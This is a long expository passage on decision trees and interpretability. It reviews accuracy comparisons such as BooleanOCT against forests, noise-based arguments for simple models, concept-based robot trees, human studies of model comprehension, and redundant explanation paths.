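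*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the tabular foundation model TabPFN-3 with XGBoost and LightGBM on eight mostly clinical data sets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on four, including diabetes (0.842, against 0.828 for XGBoost) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). It scored lower on the other four, including the intensive-care data sets MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3's relative advantage over CatBoost tends to shrink as data sets grow.

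Both comparisons are between black boxes, so they don't measure how much less accurate a small tree is. They show that which black box is most accurate depends on the data, so a tree that beats one may still lose to another. A developer who argues that a small tree loses no accuracy should compare it with a boosted ensemble and a foundation model on the same records.

### Does BooleanOCT beat random forests?

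Tu, Fan and Wu (2024), in *BooleanOCT*, describe their method as the first interpretable classification tree to outperform random forests. It uses a mixed-integer program in which each split can combine up to five yes-or-no features with "and" and "or". The eight records would need only two such splits, "are A and B both true?" and "is at least one of them true?", instead of three one-feature splits. They report that the method beats random forests by an average of 3.1 points on 20 small data sets and 1.5 points on 11 medium-sized ones.

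The forests in this comparison were unusually weak. Tu and colleagues limited every tree to a depth of 4, although forests normally get their accuracy from the votes of much deeper trees. On the Adult income data, predicting the lower income bracket for everyone is about 76 percent accurate. A forest with a depth limit of 2 reached 77.1 percent, and a single optimal tree of the same depth reached 80.6 percent.

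Monk1 and Monk2 also account for most of BooleanOCT's advantage over the forest on small data. Both data sets are artificial, and their labels follow a logical rule, which suits splits made of "and" and "or". BooleanOCT beat the forest by 22.6 points on Monk1 and 30.3 on Monk2. On the other 18 small data sets, its average lead was only about 0.8 points.

Across the small and medium data sets, BooleanOCT won 19 comparisons with the forests, tied two and lost ten. The difference was not statistically significant in Tu and colleagues' test (p = 0.341). Their results therefore support the weaker claim that BooleanOCT does about as well as forests of shallow trees.

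BooleanOCT beat the other trees by a significant margin. On the small data sets, Tu and colleagues attribute about 2.5 points of its advantage over CART to exact training and about 5 points to the richer splits, although roughly a third of those 5 points comes from a single data set, Monk2. The richer splits also make a tree harder to read, since a tree with three of them can refer to as many as 15 features. Tu and colleagues consider such a tree as interpretable as one with one-feature splits, but they did not test this with readers.

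In their tables, STreeD's ordinary optimal trees, with one-feature splits and a maximum depth of 4, were about 2 percentage points less accurate than the shallow forests on small data sets and about as accurate on medium ones (80.7 and 80.8 percent).

### The argument from noise

On some data sets, nearly every method reaches about the same accuracy. At depth 3, Tu and colleagues measured 66.2 percent for the optimal tree and 66.6 percent for the forest on COMPAS, and 71.0 and 71.4 percent on FICO credit data. Both data sets are used to predict what people will do later, which the recorded features determine only loosely.

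Semenova, Rudin and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that noisy labels, and the way analysts respond to them, lead to simple models that work well. Noise makes the labels vary more, so a complex model becomes less reliable on new cases. The analyst notices this and chooses a simpler class of models, for example by limiting the size of a tree. In the simpler class, a larger share of all models, which they call the Rashomon ratio, performs nearly as well as the best one. They also prove that adding noise to the features increases this ratio for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights.

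Suppose all the records in a leaf belong to one class, but each label has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The majority label is then wrong about 22 percent of the time in a leaf with three training records, but less than 2 percent of the time in a leaf with 25. A large tree with tiny leaves therefore learns many false rules that a small tree avoids.

Experiments by van der Linden and colleagues lead to a similar conclusion. When a weighted sum generated the labels, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than small optimal trees when there was little noise. As noise increased, the small trees became more accurate than CART, even though no small tree could match the true boundary exactly.

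The argument has a gap, however, because the Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best one in their own class. If 10 percent of small trees come close to the best small tree, finding one of them is easy, but even the best small tree may be far less accurate than a boosted ensemble. Noise gives an analyst a reason to move to a simpler class, but it doesn't guarantee that the class contains a model as accurate as the best complex one.

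More data can also remove the small tree's advantage. With about eight times as many records, the large tree's leaves that held three records would hold about 25, and it would average out the noise as well as the small tree did. An ensemble can average out much of the noise even without more records, because its trees' errors differ.

Noisy test labels also make accuracy gaps look smaller than they are. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong at random, a model that is right with probability a has a measured accuracy of

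ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × a.

With ρ = 0.2, a model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 77 percent, and one that is right 85 percent of the time scores 71 percent, so a ten-point gap appears as six. If the noise comes from clerical mistakes, the real gap is still ten points, and the four that go unmeasured represent people who receive wrong decisions. If the noise comes from chance in the outcome, as when a borrower unexpectedly loses a job, the real gap is six points.

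Finally, the argument does not apply where labels contain no noise. The Balance data set lists all 625 combinations of weights and distances on a pair of scales, and the label says which way the scales tip. Multiplying weight by distance on each side and comparing the products gives the label exactly. Tu and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.8 percent for the optimal tree and 86.0 percent for the forest, even with the forest's trees limited to depth 4.

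### Images, text and language models

Rudin's claim that interpretable models can match black boxes covers only structured data with meaningful features. Raw images fall outside this limit. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A tree of depth 4 tests at most four of these numbers for any one photograph, so it would have to recognise a dog from four brightness values. If the dog moved slightly to the left, the same pixels would show something else.

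Exact training cannot change this. Even with just one threshold per number, a dynamic programming search might already have to solve about 45 billion groups at depth 2. If the search did finish, it would prove only that no small tree over pixels does better, and all such trees could still be useless.

Small trees can classify text once it has been converted into a table. In Spambase, for example, most columns give the frequency of a particular word or character in an email. On this dataset, the optimal tree in Tu and colleagues' comparison was 88.5 percent accurate, and the shallow forest 90.8 percent. But word frequencies discard word order, so "the drug helped, not the diet" and "the diet helped, not the drug" have the same frequencies. A tree over raw text would have to test which word is in each position, and adding one word at the start would shift every word after it.

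Language models present a further obstacle because they write text by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so it can give at most 16 different answers. A tree with one leaf for each of 100,000 tokens needs 99,999 splits and a depth of at least 17, and would still be far too small to take the preceding text into account.

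### Trees over learned concepts

A developer can instead train a neural network to recognise things that people have names for, and then build a tree that splits on them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConceptTree* for a robot that stores food, heats bread and makes drinks. At each step, the robot uses a camera image to choose a skill, such as opening the microwave.

A language model proposed yes-or-no concepts for each task, such as "bread inside microwave", and people reviewed the list. A vision-language model then labeled each training image with the concepts that applied. Wen and colleagues used these labels to train a small layer on top of a fixed image network, which gives each concept a value between 0 and 1. A decision tree of depth 7 or less chooses the skill from the current values and, optionally, those from the previous step. The vision-language model is needed only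 during training.

The next table gives the average share of each task that a method completed before its first wrong choice, with values from the previous step included.

| Task | ConceptTree | Linear model over the same concepts | Vision-language model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storing fruit and snacks | 94.9% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Heating bread | 84.6% | 79.7% | 68.0% |
| Serving cola and storing milk | 95.1% | 87.3% | 19.6% |
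| Brewing coffee | 37.1% | 18.2% | 5.5% |

The tree beat the linear model on the three harder tasks, so the more readable rule was usually also the better one. The tree's advantage over the vision-language model is less informative because that model worked from a description of the task, while ConceptTree learned from expert demonstrations. A neural network trained on the same demonstrations would have been a fairer black box, but Wen and colleagues did not include one. The results for coffee also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points between training runs.

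The tree makes some mistakes easy to locate. In one case, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot opened the door instead of closing it. The path through the tree showed that the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When Wen and colleagues set the value to 1, the tree gave the correct action without retraining.

But nobody can tell from the tree why the value was 0.555 when the bread was in plain view, because the value came from the image network, which is as opaque as before. The threshold of 0.578 is hard to interpret too, because the concept is supposed to be either true or false. An exact solver could prove such a tree optimal for the given concept values, but the proof would not cover the network that produced them.

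A concept's name can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained the concept layer partly to predict the expert's next skill, because this improved the results. The value labelled "bread inside microwave" may therefore also reflect other clues in the image about what the expert did next, in which case a reader who trusts the label would misunderstand the rule. An auditor could check for this by comparing the values with people's judgements of the images, especially in unusual scenes where the concept and the expert's usual next step do not occur together.

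## Experiments on whether people understand smaller models better

An optimal tree can match a greedy tree's accuracy with far fewer leaves. The smaller tree is more transparent only if people understand it better, which no solver can prove. Papers on optimal trees usually count leaves or splits without testing whether people understand the trees better. Studies that tested people found that the count predicts some kinds of understanding well but others poorly.

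### How researchers measure understanding

In the basic test, called simulation, a participant sees the model and a new case and has to work out the model's prediction. Researchers record whether the answer is correct, how long it took and how confident the participant felt. In harder versions, participants have to say which features would need to change to alter the prediction, or whether a general statement about the model is true. Other experiments test whether people notice wrong predictions, which takes knowledge of the world as well as of the model.

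Many researchers also ask participants to rate how easy a model is to understand. Ratings are easy to collect, but a person can feel sure they understand a model they have misread. Objective measures depend on the instructions. If participants are told to put accuracy first, a harder model may slow them down without causing more mistakes.

### Trees with 3 to 11 leaves

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, put 98 questions about trees to 69 data-mining experts, students and IT specialists in Slovenia and Croatia. Seventeen of them answered only the first 30 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds, so everyone knew the subject. Four of the six tasks had right and wrong answers:

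| Task | What respondents did | Correct answers | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Found the class the tree gives to an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which features would have to change for the animal to get another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

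Question depth, which Piltaver and colleagues define as the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer, had the strongest influence on time and perceived difficulty. In the classify task, they made 18 comparisons in which only this depth changed. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of them and seemed significantly harder in 16, but it didn't lead to more wrong answers. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only when the question wasn't trivial, since a reader who follows one path can ignore the rest of the tree. In the validate and discover tasks, which involve more of the tree, the number of leaves came closer to question depth in importance.

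When respondents rated whole trees, their average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with the depth of the tree. These figures come from only 11 trees, but they fit the other results. The number of leaves is a good measure of how hard a whole tree is to understand, but a worse measure of how hard a single decision is to trace. Optimal trees have fewer leaves but hardly shorten the path of a single record, so they should mainly help people who read the whole tree.

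Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92 points. They preferred a drawn tree to a plain-text version by 2.31 points, although by then they had got used to the drawn style. They preferred meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54 points.

Negation affected performance more than question depth or the number of leaves did. Respondents were slower and made more mistakes when a statement they had to check contained a "not". This could be a problem for trees on binarised data, where half of all branches mean that a condition is false. A developer can reduce this problem by labelling the "no" branch of "is age at most 30?" as "over 30", which doesn't change the tree.

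Experience also made a difference. In the discover task, the experts got 89 percent right and the students 64 percent, even though the students had taken at least an introductory data-mining course. A tree that its developer reads easily may therefore still be hard for a loan officer to understand.

### Tables, rules and intermediate concepts

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision trees, decision tables and lists of rules in a credit-scoring task. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables, and they answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based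 Models*, point out that the effect of size was weaker in parts of the study.

The advantage of tables may not hold everywhere. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables in games, and a later one that found a preference for trees without diagonal splits. The format can be chosen after training, because any tree can be printed as a table with one row per leaf. The predictions stay the same, so the proof of optimality still holds.

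Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which kinds of complexity slow people down most. They used decision sets, collections of independent if-then rules, to describe the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the suggestion was correct.

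Some of the models used intermediate concepts, meaning combinations of facts that the reader has to work out first. In Narayanan and colleagues' forerunner of the experiment, for instance, "windy" meant that the alien was coughing or checking the news. Lage and colleagues estimated the average extra time for each addition:

| Addition to the model | Medicine | Food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One intermediate concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
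| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more repetition of a relevant condition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Repetition had no statistically significant effect, and Lage and colleagues describe the effect of model size as less clear than that of new concepts. Going from two rules to ten slowed readers about as much as adding one or two new concepts. None of these additions significantly affected accuracy, possibly because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The participants were also unusually capable. Of 900 people recruited online, only 367 remained in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions.

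People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to make simple predictions, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant is likely to ask such questions, so a tree that people can simulate easily may still be hard to use when contesting a decision.

Lage and colleagues were surprised to find that people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out an intermediate concept in full than when it used a name defined elsewhere. This may matter for decision diagrams, whose branches share tests that a tree would repeat. If readers find it tiring to jump to a shared part, a diagram could take longer to read than the tree it replaces, even with fewer nodes. The comparison is loose, however, because following an arrow is easier than looking up a definition.

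### Following a rule and finding it plausible

People sometimes say that a larger model is clearer. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of trees and rule sets from six learning algorithms and asked which they understood better. (Piltaver and colleagues report 50 students, Fürnkranz and colleagues 100.) The students favoured larger models for data on labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, and smaller ones for data on fitting contact lenses, which they knew little about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and features help people who can relate them to what they already know. But the students only gave opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that they could use the larger models more accurately.

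Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that such results conflict with others partly because researchers mean different things by "interpretable". They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it. The rule "the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days" is comprehensible, but people who know about weather would not believe it.

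Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short rules more plausible by paying online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada to compare pairs of rules. They ran five experiments with 390 participants in total. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The long one required a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. In most pairs, the two rules were about equally accurate on the data.

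Short rules had no advantage on any of the four subjects. Participants tended to find longer rules more plausible for mushrooms (rank correlation 0.37) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no measurable difference for traffic accidents and films.

Part of the preference for long rules may come from a misunderstanding of "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the people who belong to both. Adding a condition to a rule never makes the rule apply to more cases, but a reader who understands "and" as in the invitation will think it does. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions on this point. The preference disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. However, more applicants failed the stricter test, so the second group may also have differed in other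 ways.

In another experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They preferred rules with a higher success rate, but the number of films had no measurable effect on their preferences. Readers of a tree may make the same mistake and trust a leaf that is right for three records out of three more than one that is right for 90 out of 100. Printing the counts may not be enough to prevent this. Requiring a minimum number of records per node, as Florio and colleagues' program does, would rule out the smallest leaves.

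A size penalty can therefore make a tree easier to follow without making it more convincing. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, which Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. They preferred a naive Bayes model that showed how much each feature counted for or against a diagnosis. In a later study, medical experts found short rules more plausible when other typical features of the same patients were listed beside them. Such lists may help bad models gain acceptance as well as good ones. For an auditor who wants to know what a tree does, it matters more that the tree is easy to understand than that it seems plausible.

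### Whether a visible model helps people notice its mistakes

Rudin argues that a judge would see at once if an open model ignored the seriousness of a crime. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a similar expectation in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. They asked participants to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. All versions gave the same predictions for the main comparisons, so any difference had to come from how the model was presented.

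People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow the model's advice more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because participants in every group were less accurate than the model on its own.

The third experiment measured the weight that people gave to the advice, defined as

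|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. The small visible model had no significant advantage over the large black box on this measure either.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the price it predicted was far too high. In the first two experiments, seeing the formula made participants worse at correcting this error, as they stayed closer to the model's price than participants who couldn't see it.

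This was probably because the formula distracted them from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants had to price every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the visible model again made people worse at correcting the mistake when they got no warning. When a message warned them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, there was no significant difference between the groups.

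The participants were members of the public paid at most $2.50 each, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that decision trees or expert users might give different results. Still, the experiments suggest that showing people a simple model is not enough for them to catch its errors. A hospital could ask doctors to record their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction, or flag unusual patients automatically. If the model is a tree, the number of training records in a leaf is not enough to decide which cases to flag. For example, a tree that splits only on the number of bathrooms and the area's price per square metre could put the unusual one-bedroom apartment in a leaf full of large family homes, and the path to that leaf would not show the number of bedrooms.

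Transparency did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves, who knew which apartment the model would get wrong because they could read its formula. Finding such weaknesses is an auditor's job, and an auditor has more time for it than someone who has to decide the next case.

### Reading more into a tree than it shows

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They gave 99 participants explanations of a decision tree and 101 explanations of a logistic regression, a model based on a weighted sum. Both models predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as blood glucose, but the tree used only three of the seven available measurements. About four in five participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

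Each participant saw four explanations: the model itself, a ranking of its features, a map of how the prediction changes with two features, and an example of a change that would lead to a low-risk prediction. They then judged statements as true, false or impossible to infer. When the explanation contained enough information to tell whether a statement was true or false, participants were right 85 percent of the time with the map but 50 percent with the model itself. Guessing would give 33 percent. These figures combine the results for the tree and the logistic regression.

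Participants did much worse on statements that the explanation could not settle. Even among those given the example of a change, who did best, only 39 percent recognised that they couldn't tell. People given the tree were significantly less likely to recognise this than people given the logistic regression. Among participants who saw the model itself, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who didn't.

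Many participants assumed that the feature at the root of the tree was the most important. In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues reported the same mistake in *It's Just Not That Simple*, although they had given participants detailed instructions on reading a tree diagram. Bell and colleagues compared two interpretable and two black-box models that predicted which students would fail and what houses would sell for. Participants had to predict the model's output and name the feature that mattered most to it. The researchers found no significant difference between the interpretable and black-box models, and the best scores came from participants who were given black boxes.

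People may have predicted the black boxes' outputs without understanding how the models worked. Anyone can guess that a model will flag a student with poor grades, so common sense may account for some of the correct predictions. Some participants also saw SHAP scores, which rank the features directly, whereas a tree diagram shows only the order of the tests. But people did well with the black boxes even without SHAP, so the ranking cannot fully explain the results.

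Assuming that the root feature is the most important could be a more serious mistake with an optimal tree than with a CART tree. CART chooses the root feature that best separates the classes on its own, so the assumption is at least partly right. An optimal tree may start with a feature that is useless by itself, as A is in the eight-record example. Another optimal tree with B at the root makes exactly the same predictions, so whether a reader concludes that A or B matters most could depend on which tree the solver returned.

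A developer can avoid this by reporting how many errors the best tree of the same size makes without each feature. For the eight records, leaving out A or B adds two errors, and leaving out C adds none. Readers can then see that A and B matter equally, which they can't see from the diagram alone.

### Choosing a tree for its readers

Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used decision trees to teach participants to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. More rules would give people more knowledge, but too many would overload them. The participants' understanding depended on characteristics of the trees, so Cohen Arbiv and colleagues trained a model to predict it and used those predictions, rather than a simple count of splits, to choose trees. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, choosing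 trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification.

This approach makes sense when people have to apply a tree from memory, because the most accurate tree may not lead to the most accurate decisions. Suppose one tree is right for 85 percent of cases, but people follow it correctly only 80 percent of the time. Another is right for 82 percent, and people follow it correctly 95 percent of the time. If every slip reverses the answer and slips are independent of the tree's own errors, people reach 71 percent accuracy with the first tree and 79 percent with the second, but a solver that minimizes only the tree's errors would choose the first.

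An exact method can still help without a model of human understanding. Alston and colleagues list the best tree for each number of splits, and a developer could test a few of these trees on intended users.

Piltaver and colleagues propose a formula that could go into the objective. For trees with two branches at each split, one version is proportional to the average number of tests a training record passes through. Across their 11 trees, some of which had more than two branches per split, this version had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings, slightly below that of the leaf count. One of the penalties that van der Linden and colleagues used to tune optimal trees has the same form.

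Two experiments address related questions without using trees. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) examines which of several optimal solutions to a combinatorial problem people find easier to interpret. In an exploratory round with 73 participants, a solution's complexity was significantly linked to people's preferences. If a similar link holds for trees, developers could use it to choose among trees with the same objective value. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests whether a conversation can correct the kind of over-reading that Xuan and colleagues observed. Its 316 participants worked with feature scores and curves that show how a prediction changes as one feature varies.

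### From these trees to optimal ones

None of these experiments appears to have compared how well people understand optimal and greedy trees. Piltaver and colleagues used trees from a standard learning program or built them by hand, and Xuan and colleagues trained theirs with scikit-learn, which uses a version of CART.

The findings about size should still apply to optimal trees, because readers see only the finished tree, not the search that produced it. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, well within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested. A full tree of depth 4 has 16, which is outside that range, and they warn against applying their conclusions to much larger trees.

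How much readers gain from exact training also depends on how the developer uses it. If the developer uses it to match a greedy tree's accuracy with far fewer leaves, people should find the smaller tree easier to take in as a whole. If both trees have the same size limit, the optimal one will usually be a little more accurate, but there is no reason to expect people to understand it better. A useful experiment would include both comparisons, with trees trained on the same records and readers who know the subject. It would also need to test more than whether readers can predict a model's output, since the people who did this best for the apartment model were not the best at spotting when it was wrong.

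## What a count of nodes leaves out

Suppose a lender refuses an application if any of ten conditions holds, such as an unpaid court judgment or a missing address. The smallest tree for this rule has ten splits. It tests the conditions one at a time and outputs a refusal as soon as one holds. An applicant who fails only the last test has already passed the other nine. If the lender copies the whole path into a letter, the applicant gets ten reasons for the refusal, although the last one alone is enough.

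Changing the order of the conditions doesn't help, because whichever comes first, the rest of the tree has to apply the same rule to the other nine. The ten refusal paths contain 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 tests in total, and 45 of these are unnecessary for explaining a refusal. They would remain even if a solver correctly proved that no smaller tree exists.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

Let κ(x) be the class that a model gives to record x. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the class of a record v if

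κ(x) = κ(v) for every record x that agrees with v on all the features in S.

A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever the values of the others. The reason is minimal if leaving out any one feature removes the guarantee. For the applicant who fails only the tenth condition, that failure is a minimal sufficient reason by itself. An approved applicant has only one minimal sufficient reason, which includes all ten conditions.

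Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that the lender's problem is unavoidable for a rule of the form "any of m conditions". Every tree that classifies all cases correctly under such a rule has a path of m tests for which one feature is a sufficient reason. They also show that a tree has no unnecessary tests only if it is equivalent to a set of non-overlapping rules from which no condition can be dropped. They consider such trees very unlikely in practice, though the A-then-B tree for the eight records is one, because changing either feature always changes the class.

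To measure how common the problem is, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public data sets with IAI, the commercial local-search method, at a maximum depth of 6, and with ITI, a greedy program whose trees are deeper on average. In the IAI trees, 32 percent of paths included at least one unnecessary feature, compared with 47 percent in the ITI trees. These paths covered 20 and 38 percent, respectively, of all possible combinations of feature values. Some combinations are far more common than others, so the share of real people who would receive a reason with an unnecessary feature may be quite different.

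Izza and colleagues also checked six trees published in earlier papers as examples of BinOCT, GOSDT and GOSDT's forerunner OSDT, all of which aim for optimal trees. Of the 44 paths in these trees, 26 contained an unnecessary feature. Six trees are a small sample, but the theorem already shows that optimal trees can contain unnecessary features. Such features also appear in all 24 trees that Izza and colleagues took from textbooks and other publications, and date back at least to the first figure of the 1984 book on CART.

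A padded path can mislead readers as well as waste their time. One of the six trees predicts reoffending from age, prior offences and juvenile crimes. It predicts that a 20-year-old with two priors will reoffend, with or without juvenile crimes. But when he has none, the path includes the answer "no juvenile crimes", so a reader could easily think that his clean juvenile record counted against him.

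### Removing the unnecessary tests

A computer can shorten a path without changing the tree. It drops the path's features one at a time, each time checking whether a record that meets the remaining conditions could reach a leaf with a different class. If so, it puts the feature back. Each check takes at most one pass through the tree, so the total work grows only with the size of the tree times the number of features. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes an earlier version of this test. For the IAI trees, Izza and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds per tree on average, while training took 70 seconds.

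Their tic-tac-toe example shows why this works. An OSDT tree predicts whether X wins from the five squares on the board's diagonals. On one path, X holds the bottom-right and top-right corners but none of the other three squares, and the tree predicts a win. Three other paths lead to the opposite prediction. The first differs from the winning path only at the bottom-right corner, the second only at the top-right corner, and the third at both top corners. To rule out each of them, a reason must include at least one square where that path differs. The bottom-right and top-right corners are enough, so the other three tests are unnecessary.

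Two corners are not enough to win a game of tic-tac-toe. The shortened reason correctly explains how the tree, which is only 83 percent accurate, classifies the board, but it does not match the rules of the game.

The method finds a minimal reason but not always the smallest one. Finding the smallest means choosing as few features as possible with at least one from every list, like the earlier problem of choosing a group with a member from every committee. With binarised data, a reason can also include redundant conditions, because the basic method doesn't account for the fact that everyone aged at most 30 is also aged at most 40. Izza and colleagues describe a version that lets developers add such rules.

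Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. That is right about raw paths but too harsh on trees. Somebody who wants to know the lender's whole policy can read the ten-split tree as a list of ten conditions. A lender can also remove the redundant conditions from every letter with little effort, but it has to actually do this rather than assume that the path is the explanation.

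An applicant may care more about what would have changed the result. For a decision tree, a computer can list every minimal set of features whose change could alter the result. Each set comes from a path to another class, so there are never more sets than such paths.

### Questions that are easy for trees and hard for networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose comparing models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions. They consider models with yes-or-no features and two classes. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed to answer a question grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

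| Question | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change that would alter the prediction? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Are these features a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

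A coNP-complete problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder. #P-complete problems are the counting equivalent of NP-complete ones.

A computer can answer questions about a tree quickly by checking its leaves one by one. To find the smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved, it counts how many of the applicant's answers differ from those on the path to each approving leaf, and takes the minimum. To count approvals among ten features, it adds 2⁷ = 128 combinations for an approving leaf at depth 3, 2⁶ = 64 for one at depth 4, and so on. A neural network has no leaves to check. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds that trees have the same advantage over multilayer networks for questions of the form "would I have been refused even if my income had been higher?".

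These results support the common view that trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but they don't settle whether trees are easier to explain than weighted sums. Counting is hard for a weighted sum, although Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can approximate the count efficiently. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard only for large trees. The smallest reason may include features that aren't on the record's own path, but a tree of depth 4 tests at most 15 features, and a computer can try all 32,768 subsets of them.

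Barceló and colleagues define interpretability by how much work a computer must do to answer questions about a model, rather than how much work a reader must do. They do not claim that this is the right definition. It still matters to an auditor, who would often rather have a computer answer such questions exactly than work through the model by hand.

### Diagonal splits and Boolean rules

An objective that penalizes each node favors trees that put as much as possible into every node they use. Ordinary splits can't hold much, but a diagonal split can combine many conditions in one node. The lender's ten-split tree, for example, shrinks to a single node that counts how many of the ten conditions hold and tests whether the count is at least 1. The model is ten times smaller by node count, but someone checking an approval still has to look up ten facts.

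That split is at least easy to put into words. Most learned weights are not equal. Suppose another lender approves an application if

2 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) + (years at current address) − 3 × (missed payments) ≥ 6.

An applicant with €3,000 a month, a new address and no missed payments scores exactly 6 and is accepted. So is one with €1,000 a month, ten years at the same address and two missed payments. The lender can't tell applicants what income it requires without knowing the other two values, and each missed payment raises the requirement by €1,500. The weights also don't show which feature matters most. If the developer enters income in euros instead of thousands of euros, its weight falls from 2 to 0.002, but the decisions stay the same.

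Diagonal splits can also make it harder for a computer to check whether any record can reach a given leaf. Suppose a tree first tests whether a weighted sum of yes-or-no features is at most 100 and then, for records that pass, whether the same sum is at least 100. A record reaches the last leaf only if its weights add up to exactly 100. Deciding whether such a record exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. With one-feature splits, reading the path to a leaf is enough to tell whether any record can reach it.

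In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) consider diagonal splits hard to interpret on most data sets. They make an exception for splits on two features, which a developer can draw as a line on a chart.

Tu and colleagues also think diagonal splits are hard to interpret, which is why *BooleanOCT* combines features with "and" and "or" instead. One of their aims is to avoid repeated subtrees. Van Dijk's health example, in which men over 60 are at high risk and so is anyone who smokes and is overweight, shows what this achieves:

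| Model | Nodes | Conditions to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree with one-feature splits | 6 | 6 |
| Decision diagram | 4 | 4 |
| Tree with Boolean rules | 2 | 4 |

The Boolean tree has a third as many nodes as the ordinary tree but two thirds as many conditions. It has half as many nodes as the diagram but the same number of conditions.

A Boolean rule is also easier to interpret on one branch than on the other. If a record passes a rule that joins five conditions with "and", all five hold. A record that fails could have any of 31 combinations of answers, which the "no" branch doesn't distinguish. Explaining the result to someone on that branch requires checking which conditions failed.

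### Trees with a curve at each node

Upadhya and Cohen propose keeping one feature per node but replacing the threshold with a curve. A record goes left if the curve is at or below zero for its value of the feature, and right otherwise. One node can therefore separate people who are under 25 or over 60 from everyone in between. In their demonstration on artificial data, two such nodes replace six ordinary splits.

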